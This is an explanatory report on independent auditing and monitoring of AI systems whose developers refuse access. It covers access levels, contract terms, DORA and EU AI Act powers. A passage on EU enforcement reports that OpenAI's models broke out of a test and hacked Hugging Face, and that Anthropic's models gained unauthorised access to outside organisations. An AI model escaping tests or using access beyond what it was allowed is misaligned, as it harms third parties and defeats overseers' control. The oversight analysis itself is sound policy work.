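# Third-party oversight of AI systems whose developers refuse access

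## What outside oversight needs and who can refuse it

Third-party oversight means that an AI system is checked by someone independent of the organisations that built it and use it. An audit examines the system, or its developer's claims about it, over a fixed period. Monitoring tracks the system continuously while it runs. Accountants and food inspectors do similar work, usually with legal backing, but much AI oversight still depends on the consent of the company being inspected, and companies sometimes refuse.

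The developer builds the model or tool. The operator runs it, and so controls the servers, the records and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. For most commercial AI, the developer and the operator are the same company. A deployer is an organisation that uses the tool in its own work or products, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website.

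An outside party can inspect or monitor an AI system only as far as its operator, or a law that binds the operator, allows. In that sense, nobody can impose oversight on an operator who refuses. This claim is about authority and control. Inspection may be technically easy once an operator grants access, and a developer may have good reasons to refuse. There are three possible exceptions, each of which needs testing against evidence. A state can compel an operator to give access. A developer can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, making everyone who runs a copy an operator too. Some behaviour is also visible from outside, to anyone who has an account or is affected by one of the system's decisions.

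### What an auditor has to be able to do

At the least, an auditor has to send inputs to the system and read its outputs. To examine more than surface behaviour, it also has to see the model's internal computations, read the logs and ask staff how things work in practice. It also has to be free to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 kinds of source, five of them public, that an audit of a leading AI company might draw on, from model weights to board minutes and casual conversations with employees.

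The operator controls nearly everything else on the list. Prompts reach a closed model only through the operator's servers, and answers come back through its filters. The operator can also cap the number of prompts or close the account. The weights are on its machines and its software writes the logs, so the operator decides what the logs record and how long to keep them. Its employees answer to it and usually owe it confidentiality.

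A developer tends to have more say over what an auditor publishes when the auditor has deeper access. An outsider who tests a product can publish the results without permission, although *AI auditing* (2024) notes that such auditors may face corporate retaliation and attacks on their methods. An auditor who wants non-public information normally signs a contract for it. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as bespoke and rarely public, and they find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

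### Levels of access

Software testers have long classified tests by how much of the system the tester can see, and AI auditors adopted their terms. Later work builds on the version set out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024).

Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs, which is enough to test, for example, whether a hiring tool scores the same application differently when only the applicant's apparent race changes. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. An evaluator can use those probabilities to estimate directly how likely a dangerous answer is, while a black-box tester would have to ask the same question many times and count the dangerous answers.

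White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's weights and activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) and fine-tune the model (train it further). Casper and colleagues illustrate the benefit with sycophancy, a model's tendency to give users the answers they want to hear. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot adjusts its answers to suit the user's politics. The auditor can only try examples with black-box access, but white-box access also makes it possible to train a small classifier on the activations and check whether it can detect the user's politics there. If the classifier finds nothing, that is stronger evidence against this kind of sycophancy than any number of answers that show no sign of it.

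Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, including training data, code, documents, internal test results, logs and staff. Researchers searched training datasets that are widely used and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. They could not have traced a problem to that material just by chatting with the finished model.

When Casper and colleagues wrote, all publicly known voluntary outside audits of the leading closed models had been black-box, supplemented by a little documentation. They argue against relying on such audits because a model has far too many possible inputs to test. Without further assumptions, a finite set of queries can prove that a fault exists but not that the model has none. The auditor's guesses about what to ask also bias the result, and the auditor cannot study the model separately from the filters around it.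 A developer who knows the test questions can also fix those particular answers and leave the underlying flaw in place. Google took roughly the opposite position in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

Others rate black-box access more highly. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare it to crash-testing a car without inspecting every component, and think it more than enough in many cases. They point out that a finished hiring model's behaviour can settle whether it discriminates, while training data alone cannot, because the same data can produce both fair and unfair models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) likewise treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, since it yields concrete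 evidence about the actual system. The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Black-box testing shows what a system does under chosen conditions, but it is a poor way to find out whether the system could ever do something, which is usually the question with dangerous capabilities.

The current taxonomy comes from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). It separates access to the model, information about the model, and time, then combines them into three levels. Each level includes the model access of the level above it in the table.

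| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries and outputs; the model's raw reasoning; versions without refusal training; filters that the evaluator can switch off | System prompt; outline of training data; description of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; word probabilities; responses of the safety filters | Tool configurations; detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
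| AL3 (white-box) | Full activations and gradients (which show how small internal changes alter the output); the filters themselves | Detailed breakdown of training data; full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Practice fell short of even AL1, the least demanding level. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week to test it, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model.

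AL1, the lowest of the three levels, also gives more access than an ordinary customer has. Customers cannot turn off the safety filters or query a version of the model that was not trained to refuse requests. Even AL1 therefore requires the operator's consent, and an outsider without it has less access than AL1 provides.

Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently, so a vendor's offer of "grey-box access" in a negotiation is ambiguous. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box, while Charnock and colleagues count most of it as grey-box. The raw reasoning a model writes out before it answers is black-box material for Charnock and colleagues but grey-box for Brundage and colleagues. A buyer would do better to ask for a list of what the auditor can see and do.

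### Who is asking

An overseer can have one of three relationships with an AI system. It may run the system itself, as a developer's internal safety team does, or anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. It may have a contract with the operator. Or it may have no agreement with the operator except, perhaps, the terms that every user accepts.

The usual division of audits into first-, second- and third-party does not clearly separate auditors hired by the developer from those with no contract with it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji et al., 2022) describes third-party auditors as ostensibly independent parties engaged specifically to do the audit, which would include a firm that the developer hires. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves the term for organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer. Both kinds of auditor may be honest, but they have different access.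 According to *AI auditing*, auditors with no formal connection to their target typically struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the access that each type of auditor typically has. Internal teams have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have either white-box or grey-box access. Outside researchers, civil society groups and users have black-box access. Skill does not explain this order, since a university laboratory may know more about probing a model than the firm contracted to audit it.

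Suppose a company uses three AI agents, programs that carry out a task in steps and call on other software as they go. Vendor A's agent reads incoming invoices, vendor B's checks them against orders, and vendor C's prepares the payments. Each vendor runs its agent on its own servers. The company buys a monitoring tool from a fourth vendor, D, to watch all three agents and raise an alarm when something goes wrong. A and B agree to send D their internal logs, but C declines.

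D has a contract with the company but none with C. The company does have a contract with C, and it can show D the request that went into C's agent and the payment instruction that came out. Unless C tells its customers, however, the company does not know which records the agent consulted, what the agent tried first, or whether C swapped the underlying model overnight, so it cannot show D any of this. If a correct request goes in and the wrong supplier gets paid, D can place the error at C's stage but has little means of explaining it.

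### Why a developer might refuse

Real companies hold positions similar to Vendor C's. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes "protected reasoning", the model's internal record of working through a task, which can contain information missing from the final answer. OpenAI guards this record because it can help others reproduce the model.

The method of copying is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission, through more than 16 million exchanges and roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that defences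 tightened by October cut harvested data by around 90 to 99 percent. It gives a safety reason for them as well as a commercial one, which is that companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their capabilities.

Restrictions of this kind affect customers too. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, presents protecting exact reasoning traces as a matter of cyber safety. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei, a blogger, objects that users pay for that reasoning and need it to trace what autonomous agents did, since it is often the first sign that a process is going astray. D would make much the same complaint about C. Both sides have a point,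 because the record that would let D reconstruct a mistake may also help a rival train a copy.

Outside access also raises worries about trade secrets. Cen and colleagues observe that an auditor with the training data, the training procedure and the model could recreate the system entirely. Smaller disclosures also add up. An evaluator can work out some of a model's architecture from its word probabilities, and one who serves several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

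*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence institute RUSI written with Google's support, gives the fullest account of the security issues. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from Drift, a third-party chatbot that plugs into companies' Salesforce systems, and used them to take large volumes of customer data. A monitoring tool like D's could well hold similar credentials. Hurel and colleagues concede that some of the threats they list are still hypothetical, and most of their examples did not arise from audits, though the LLaMA leak comes closest.

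Privacy is another reason to refuse access, since an agent's logs may contain personal data and possibly details of other customers' business. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law limits access to some datasets and that export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information, so a developer is not always free to grant access. Audits also take up staff time and can delay a release.

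It is less clear that these concerns justify a flat refusal. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that let an auditor run white-box analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers, as well as secure rooms on site and the confidentiality duties that financial auditors already accept. They suspect that employees are a bigger source of leaks than auditors, because AI companies often hire from one another. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within reach with existing safeguards, though they admit that some privacy-preserving tools are not yet efficient enough for reliable use at scale. The copying argument is also weaker against auditors than it first appears. The campaign against Claude used accounts with the kind of black-box access that developers sell to the public, and a known auditor under contract is much easier to monitor than 24,000 fake accounts.

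Cen and colleagues also list the wish to avoid scrutiny of the company's practices as a motive for refusing access. Outsiders have difficulty telling this motive from the respectable ones because the company often withholds the evidence that would distinguish them. Brundage and colleagues borrow a rule from financial auditing, under which the auditor should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If C gave no good reason, D would count the missing logs against C in its report to the company, though C could still withhold them.

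## What contracts can and cannot secure

The company in the invoice example could have made access to the logs a condition of the sale. C would then have had to agree or lose the customer, and if it agreed, withholding the logs later would be a breach of contract. How much that helps depends on who signed the contract, what it covers and what a court or arbitrator would do about a breach.

### Who a contract binds

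Under the rule of privity, a contract creates rights and duties only for its parties, so D, which has no contract with C, cannot demand C's logs. The company can demand them if its contract with C provides for this, and can then pass them to D if the confidentiality terms allow.

Many legal systems relax the rule for promises that benefit an outsider. English and American courts will generally let a named outsider enforce such a promise if the two parties agreed that it could. The company and C could therefore name D in their contract as entitled to receive the logs. But two parties cannot use a contract to impose a duty on an outsider who never agreed to it.

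Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in late November 2026, an ordinary business customer cannot transfer its rights to anyone else, such as an auditor, without Anthropic's written consent. The customer can share Anthropic's confidential information with agents and advisers who need it and accept equally strict confidentiality duties. An auditor working for the customer could therefore see what the customer sees, but no more.

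### A right-to-audit clause, part by part

A right-to-audit clause lets a customer, or someone it appoints, inspect a supplier. OpenAI (2025) includes one in its *Data Processing Addendum*, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the personal data OpenAI handles for business customers.

OpenAI accepts inspections only "to the extent required by Data Protection Laws", and only where they are necessary to confirm that it handles personal data as agreed. An inspector could ask who at OpenAI can see the names on a batch of invoices, but the clause gives no right to ask why the model approved the wrong invoice.

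OpenAI asks for a reasonable written request but doesn't specify how many days' notice a customer must give. It allows one inspection a year, which must disrupt its business as little as possible. That may be enough to check how a company stores data, but it is of little use to a monitor like D, which needs a steady supply of logs. A supplier could also change its systems the week after an inspection, and the customer would have no right to inspect them again for almost a year.

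The customer may send someone else to inspect on its behalf after signing a suitable confidentiality agreement, and it pays the whole cost. The results become OpenAI's confidential information, so an auditor could report a fault to its client but could not normally publish it or warn other customers. Where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of its existing audit reports instead of allowing an inspection.

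The addendum gives the customer no specific remedy if OpenAI refuses an audit, so the customer has to rely on the main agreement and the general law. By contrast, a customer who objects to a new sub-processor (another firm that handles personal data for OpenAI) can end the contract and recover prepaid fees if the two sides cannot settle the matter.

A clause that would help D has to be more specific. C might promise to send D a daily record of the documents its agent opened, the other software it called and the model version it ran. It might also promise to announce model changes in advance and to keep its logs for a fixed period. The contract would then have to state what the company gets if C breaks these promises, such as a reduced fee or help moving to another vendor. *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0*, from ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria, suggests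 that buyers consider asking about event logs and change logs when they invite bids. Its list of contract terms includes "Right to audit, as applicable", but the guidance leaves the drafting to the buyer's lawyers.

### When the supplier refuses anyway

The usual remedy for breach of contract is money, and the customer has to show that the breach caused a loss and how large it was. This is hard when the supplier has refused an audit, because the loss depends on what the audit would have found, and the supplier holds the evidence. An arbitrator can often order a party to produce documents, but only after the customer has started a case.

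Standard terms also limit how much a customer can recover. Anthropic caps its liability for damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits and other indirect losses. If C used the same cap, the company paid C $50,000 a year, and C's agent sent $300,000 to the wrong supplier, the company could recover at most $50,000, unless the applicable law overrode the cap. The version of OpenAI's services agreement that the US government approved for its own buyers in April 2026 also sets the cap at 12 months' payments, but makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A customer could argue that deliberately ignoring an audit clause is wilful misconduct, though it might not win.

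The company's real aim is a court order making C open its logs. Lawyers call this specific performance, and courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States treat it as exceptional. They ask whether money would be an adequate substitute, and they are reluctant to order anything vague or anything they would have to keep supervising. A court is therefore much more likely to order C to hand over last month's logs than to order it to cooperate with a monitor for two years. Courts in Germany and some other civil-law countries are more willing, at least in principle, to order a party to do what it promised.

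Anthropic's terms leave both sides free to ask for a court order. OpenAI's standard business agreement of May 2025 goes further for leaks of confidential information. Both sides accept that money alone would not make up for such a leak, which a party would need to argue to get a court order. The agreement has no similar sentence about refused access.

The customer can also end the contract. Threatening to do so may work on a vendor that needs the business, but the threat is weaker when the customer's operations depend on the tool. If the company drops C's agent, for example, it needs another way to prepare its payments. Leaving can also destroy evidence. OpenAI deletes a customer's content within thirty days of the end of the agreement, unless the law requires it to keep the material or the customer has arranged otherwise in writing. A customer leaving over a refused audit should arrange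 for the content to be kept before ending the contract.

Suppliers can act more quickly than their customers. Anthropic may suspend a customer's service if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking certain rules, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. A customer with a claim against Anthropic has to try informal talks first and may have to wait 45 days before starting arbitration.

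### Further down the supply chain

Suppose C agrees to everything the company asks for, including daily logs for D, but it then turns out that C rents the model behind its agent from a fifth firm, E. E has no contract with the company or D and has not promised anyone an audit. C can hand over its own record of what it sent to E's model and what came back, but not E's internal logs, because it never had them.

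Even if C is willing to explain to D how E's model works, C's contract with E may forbid it. If E uses terms like Anthropic's, C can share E's confidential information only with its own staff, agents and advisers, and must not support anyone else's attempt to reverse engineer the service.

The standard answer is a flow-down clause, in which a supplier promises to impose the same duties on its own suppliers. In its data addendum, for example, OpenAI agrees to place comparable obligations on its sub-processors and accepts liability for what they do, subject to the limits in the main agreement. The company could ask C for a similar promise covering E.

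If C promises a company the right to inspect a model that E supplies, the promise binds only C. If E refuses inspection, C can break its promise or find another model, but most likely it will refuse to make the promise in the first place. Even if E agrees, the right to inspect belongs to C unless E also makes the promise to the company or names it as a beneficiary. E may also rent its servers from another firm, which would have to agree as well.

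Bargaining power also tends to shrink along the chain. The company may be an important customer for C, but C may be one of E's thousands of customers and may have accepted E's standard terms with a click. An open-weight model would avoid this problem, since C could run the model itself and would have the weights and logs to show.

### What the large providers' terms allow

The terms of Anthropic and OpenAI give an idea of what C would probably have accepted from E.

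| Subject | Anthropic: commercial terms, November 2026 | OpenAI: agreement for US government buyers, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Forbidden, as is helping others to attempt it | Forbidden for "any aspect of the Services" |
| Competitor use | No building a competing product or training competing models | No using outputs to develop competing models, apart from permitted exceptions |
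| Getting round safeguards | Not in the list of restrictions, though a separate Usage Policy also applies | Customers may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" |
| Benchmarking | Not in the list of restrictions | Not in the list of restrictions |
| Suspension | Grounds include a reasonable belief that the customer is breaking the rules | Only where the law requires it or for a security emergency |
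| Audit | No right to inspect in the main terms | A copy of the latest security audit reports, at most once a year |

An auditor can probably benchmark a system within the rules by running a few thousand ordinary test questions and counting the errors. Some database companies have long barred customers from publishing benchmark results, but neither AI company includes such a ban among these restrictions.

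An auditor looking for dangerous behaviour is in a harder position. To find out whether a determined user could get weapons instructions out of a model, the auditor has to try to bypass its safeguards, which OpenAI forbids its customers to do. Working out a model's architecture from its word probabilities looks a lot like reverse engineering. D could even have trouble with the rule on competitors if it trained its own fault-detecting model on OpenAI's outputs, because it is unclear when a monitoring product competes with the product it monitors. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its account, and the breach may raise questions under computer-misuse law.

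Auditors can sometimes get permission elsewhere. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists separate policies on research access and on reporting security flaws in good faith, and evaluators who work with AI laboratories usually have their own agreements. Anthropic revised its Usage Policy on 12 November 2026. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to online terms, the revision added a verification programme for cybersecurity research that could help attackers as well as defenders. In each case, the developer still decides who qualifies.

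The duty to provide information falls mostly on the customer. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with its reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the service. The main terms put no similar duty on Anthropic to answer questions about its models. Anthropic can also change the terms on 30 days' notice, so a customer who wants lasting access should secure it in a separately signed agreement.

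OpenAI's agreement with the US government shows what a very large buyer can negotiate. ConductAtlas found that OpenAI's standard terms dated January 2026 were still in place on 21 October, and its machine-written summary lists breach of the agreement or of OpenAI's policies as one ground for suspension. The government version omits that ground. It also obliges OpenAI to keep providing the service during a dispute, which addresses much of the problem of depending on OpenAI. Yet its paragraph on audit reports is identical to the one OpenAI offered ordinary businesses in May 2025. Individual agencies may have negotiated more, but the shared agreement protects continuity of service much better than it protects any right to inspect OpenAI's systems.

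### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

The strongest case for relying on contracts comes from European finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets rules to help financial firms withstand and recover from technology failures. It covers banks, insurers and investment firms, among others, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. It has applied since 17 January 2025, the date listed in EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022).

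Article 30 sets out what these firms must put in their contracts with technology suppliers. Some terms are required in every such contract, and stricter ones apply when the service supports a critical or important function, roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. Contracts for those functions must provide "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 30.3(e)(i)*. The financial firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator all hold these rights, and they can copy documents that are critical to the supplier's operations. The supplier may not use its other contracts or internal policies to obstruct these rights. A clause like OpenAI's, which allows one inspection a year and only for personal data, would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

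The rights also have to extend to subcontractors. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/532* (2025) allows a financial firm to let a supplier subcontract a critical service only if the subcontractor grants the firm and the authorities the same rights of access and inspection. The firm must also check in advance for obstacles to using those rights. If the company in the example were an insurer and C's payment agent supported a critical function, E would probably have to accept inspection too, or the insurer could not lawfully sign with C on those terms.

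Suppliers must also announce material changes to their subcontracting, and wait until the financial firm approves them or the notice period ends without an objection. C therefore could not replace E with another model provider without giving notice. But a new version of E's own model might not count as a change to the subcontracting, so D could still get one without warning.

Under DORA, E can still avoid the audit clause by refusing the business, because these duties fall mainly on the financial firm. The exception is a separate oversight regime for suppliers that EU authorities designate as critical. If C goes ahead with a change over the firm's objection, the firm's remedy under the European Commission's rules is again to terminate the contract. But E cannot easily hold out for a bank that asks for less, because every EU bank needs the same clause for the same kind of service. By refusing,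 E could lose a large part of the European financial market rather than a single customer.

What "unrestricted" covers is also less certain for an AI model. The drafters were thinking of outages and cyberattacks, and the wording does not mention weights, activations or reasoning records. The first serious disagreement will probably be about whether these are included. A bank could reasonably claim access to all of them, and a supplier could reply that the bank needs none of them to check whether the service will stay up.

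DORA's detailed rules allow pooled audits, in which several customers of one supplier appoint a single team and share the cost. This avoids the waste of every bank sending its own team, and it helps small firms most, since few of them could afford specialists in AI models. But the members have to agree on what to examine, so the audit may miss a fault that appears only in one member's set-up.

### Certificates in place of inspection

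A supplier with thousands of customers has good reason to prefer certificates to visits, since an inspector sent by one customer may see another's data. Anthropic directs customers to a Trust & Compliance Center that holds security certifications and SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's controls worked over a period, usually several months. OpenAI's audit reports also cover the design and effectiveness of its security policies, procedures and controls.

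For data security, such a report may well be better evidence than a short visit by a customer, because the accountant has more time and knows what to look for. But the report doesn't test how the AI behaves. C could have excellent passwords, encrypted storage and a clean report, and its agent could still pay the wrong supplier. The report also may not cover every service equally. OpenAI warns customers that its beta services have not gone through the same auditing as the rest.

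Under DORA's detailed rules, financial firms may use certificates and suppliers' own audit reports, but for critical functions they may not rely on these alone over time. The same rule seems about right for AI tools. A certificate can replace routine inspections, provided the customer keeps the right to inspect when something goes wrong that the certificate does not cover.

### Promises and practice

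Contract texts are good evidence of what a company promised and when, although published terms are only a starting offer and the negotiated contracts of large customers are mostly private. The texts are poor evidence of what happens afterwards, because they cannot show how often customers use their audit rights, how often suppliers refuse audits, or whether anyone has obtained an order under such a clause to open an AI system.

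Disputes may not reveal much either, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms send most of them to arbitration, which is usually private. OpenAI's agreements also forbid either side from making public statements about the relationship without the other's written permission, so a customer might not be free to say that OpenAI had refused its audit request. Financial regulators may know more, because DORA requires firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, but regulators do not normally publish those registers.

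## What statutes and courts can compel

An AI supplier can avoid DORA by turning down financial firms' business, but it has less choice when a law applies to it directly. Even without a contract, a state can demand a company's documents or order it to open a system, and can fine it for refusing. The EU has had this kind of power over the makers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026. American law mostly requires developers to publish information about themselves, although courts can order a company to hand over evidence once someone sues.

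### The EU's power to examine a model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Under the Act, a model's provider is whoever puts it on the EU market, usually the developer. Every provider must keep technical documentation. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or the loss of human control.

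Article 91 lets the European Commission demand this documentation, along with any other information it needs to check a provider's compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the foundation for everything else, because the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, cannot judge compliance without reliable information about what a model can do. Under Article 91, however, the provider itself supplies that information.

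*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office examine the model itself if a provider's answers under Article 91 are insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the examination. It may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and the provider has to comply.

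That wording left open how deep the access could go. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows access to include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. This access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. The Commission can therefore order white-box access to closed models, which Charnock and colleagues found in January had not been tried.

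The regulation also addresses two ways a provider can hamper an evaluator without openly refusing access. A provider must not impose technical limits that seriously impede the work, and the Commission can specify how fast the access has to be. It can also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the test questions and fix only those answers.

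Providers do not choose the experts and cannot veto them, but they can object with reasons if they think an expert lacks the required independence or skill. When the Commission assesses independence, it must consider any contracts the expert had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible but may shrink the pool of experts, because evaluators often gain their experience with advanced models by working under contract for developers.

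### What refusal costs

Under the EU AI Act, fines for refusing access can reach €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The ceiling is the same for breaking the Act's other rules on general-purpose models, so a developer hiding a serious violation might prefer to refuse access and be fined for that instead.

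The Commission's power over the market makes refusing access less attractive to developers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The July regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

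Fines take longer because a provider has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, can ask to see the file, and can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court, by which point most of today's models will be long out of use.

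Article 92 relies on the provider to supply access and does not let officials seize the weights. A developer willing to pay the fine and lose the EU market could therefore keep refusing.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mätzler found the "Simple request for information" more complex than its title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

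The EU sent requests, mostly about safety and copyright, to more than 30 companies, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

The Commission then focused on OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. The AI Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

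In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" so far and was assessing the replies. Both companies therefore answered when the law required it. Neither has yet had to give access to a model under Article 92, so it is unclear whether a leading developer would comply with an order for access to its weights or fight it in court.

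A court might also find that the Act does not cover these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question whether it covers models that escape from a test. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk properly, but legal experts had questioned that reading in October. If the exemption applies, the Commission can examine a model on sale but may have little power over one still in the laboratory, which is where both companies' models got out of control.

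The AI Office is also small. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is few people to read replies from more than 30 companies, let alone examine the models. An open letter that Uuk summarises complains that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

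### What the AI Act offers a customer

The Commission's access does not extend to customers or their auditors. Experts who examine a model for the Commission must keep business secrets confidential, so they could not tell D, the monitoring firm in the invoice example, what they had found.

C gets somewhat more from the Act. If C builds its payment agent on E's general-purpose model, E must give C certain documentation, whatever their contract says. C can also report E to the AI Office through a dedicated channel, and the Commission must let C comment before it closes any proceedings that began with C's complaint. This fills part of the gap that contracts leave further down the supply chain, but the documentation describes the model in general, so C can't use it to find out why the agent paid the wrong supplier in a particular case.

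The Act treats C's agent itself as an AI system, but its heaviest duties for systems apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which don't include preparing payments to suppliers. A high-risk system must record events automatically, and its provider and deployer must each keep any logs they control for at least six months. National authorities can demand those logs from the provider, along with training data and, under stricter conditions, source code, but a deployer's own auditor has no such right.

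*AI Audits*, a policy memo from September 2025, notes that the Act explicitly requires third-party audits only in these high-risk rules. Even there, providers of most listed uses can assess their own systems, and only some systems need certification by an outside body. The Act requires no regular outside audit for general-purpose models. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks providers of the riskiest models to include any independent evaluations in their reports, or to explain why there are none.

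Most of the high-risk rules are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A company whose hiring-software vendor refuses to keep proper logs therefore cannot rely on the Act's logging rules until December 2027.

### Researchers and the Digital Services Act

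The Digital Services Act comes closer to giving outsiders their own right of access. Article 40 lets researchers obtain internal data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, in order to study systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content or effects on elections.

A researcher applies to a national regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, which checks whether the researcher belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the result and can protect the data. If the application passes, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object that it does not have the data or that disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. The procedure opened in October 2025, once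 detailed rules were in place.

AI oversight could borrow much from this arrangement. C could still raise a genuine concern about trade secrets, but it would not decide whether that concern was sufficient, and it would have to offer an alternative rather than simply refuse. For now, Article 40 reaches AI mainly where it forms part of a large platform or search engine, and an independent vendor like C is far too small to be covered.

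Article 40 also gives researchers, including those at non-profit bodies, access to data already public on a platform. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping (copying pages in bulk with software), and its application process put unnecessary barriers in their way. The fine also covered misleading "verified" badges and a poor advertising archive. It was the first fine under the DSA and came two years after the Commission opened its investigation.

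The Commission gave X 90 working days to submit a plan for fixing researchers' access. American officials attacked the fine as censorship, and later in December 2025 the US government imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who championed the DSA, and four people from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026. The case shows that a regulator can punish a company for denying researchers access, but that fines are a slow way to secure that access.

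### American laws without an audit requirement

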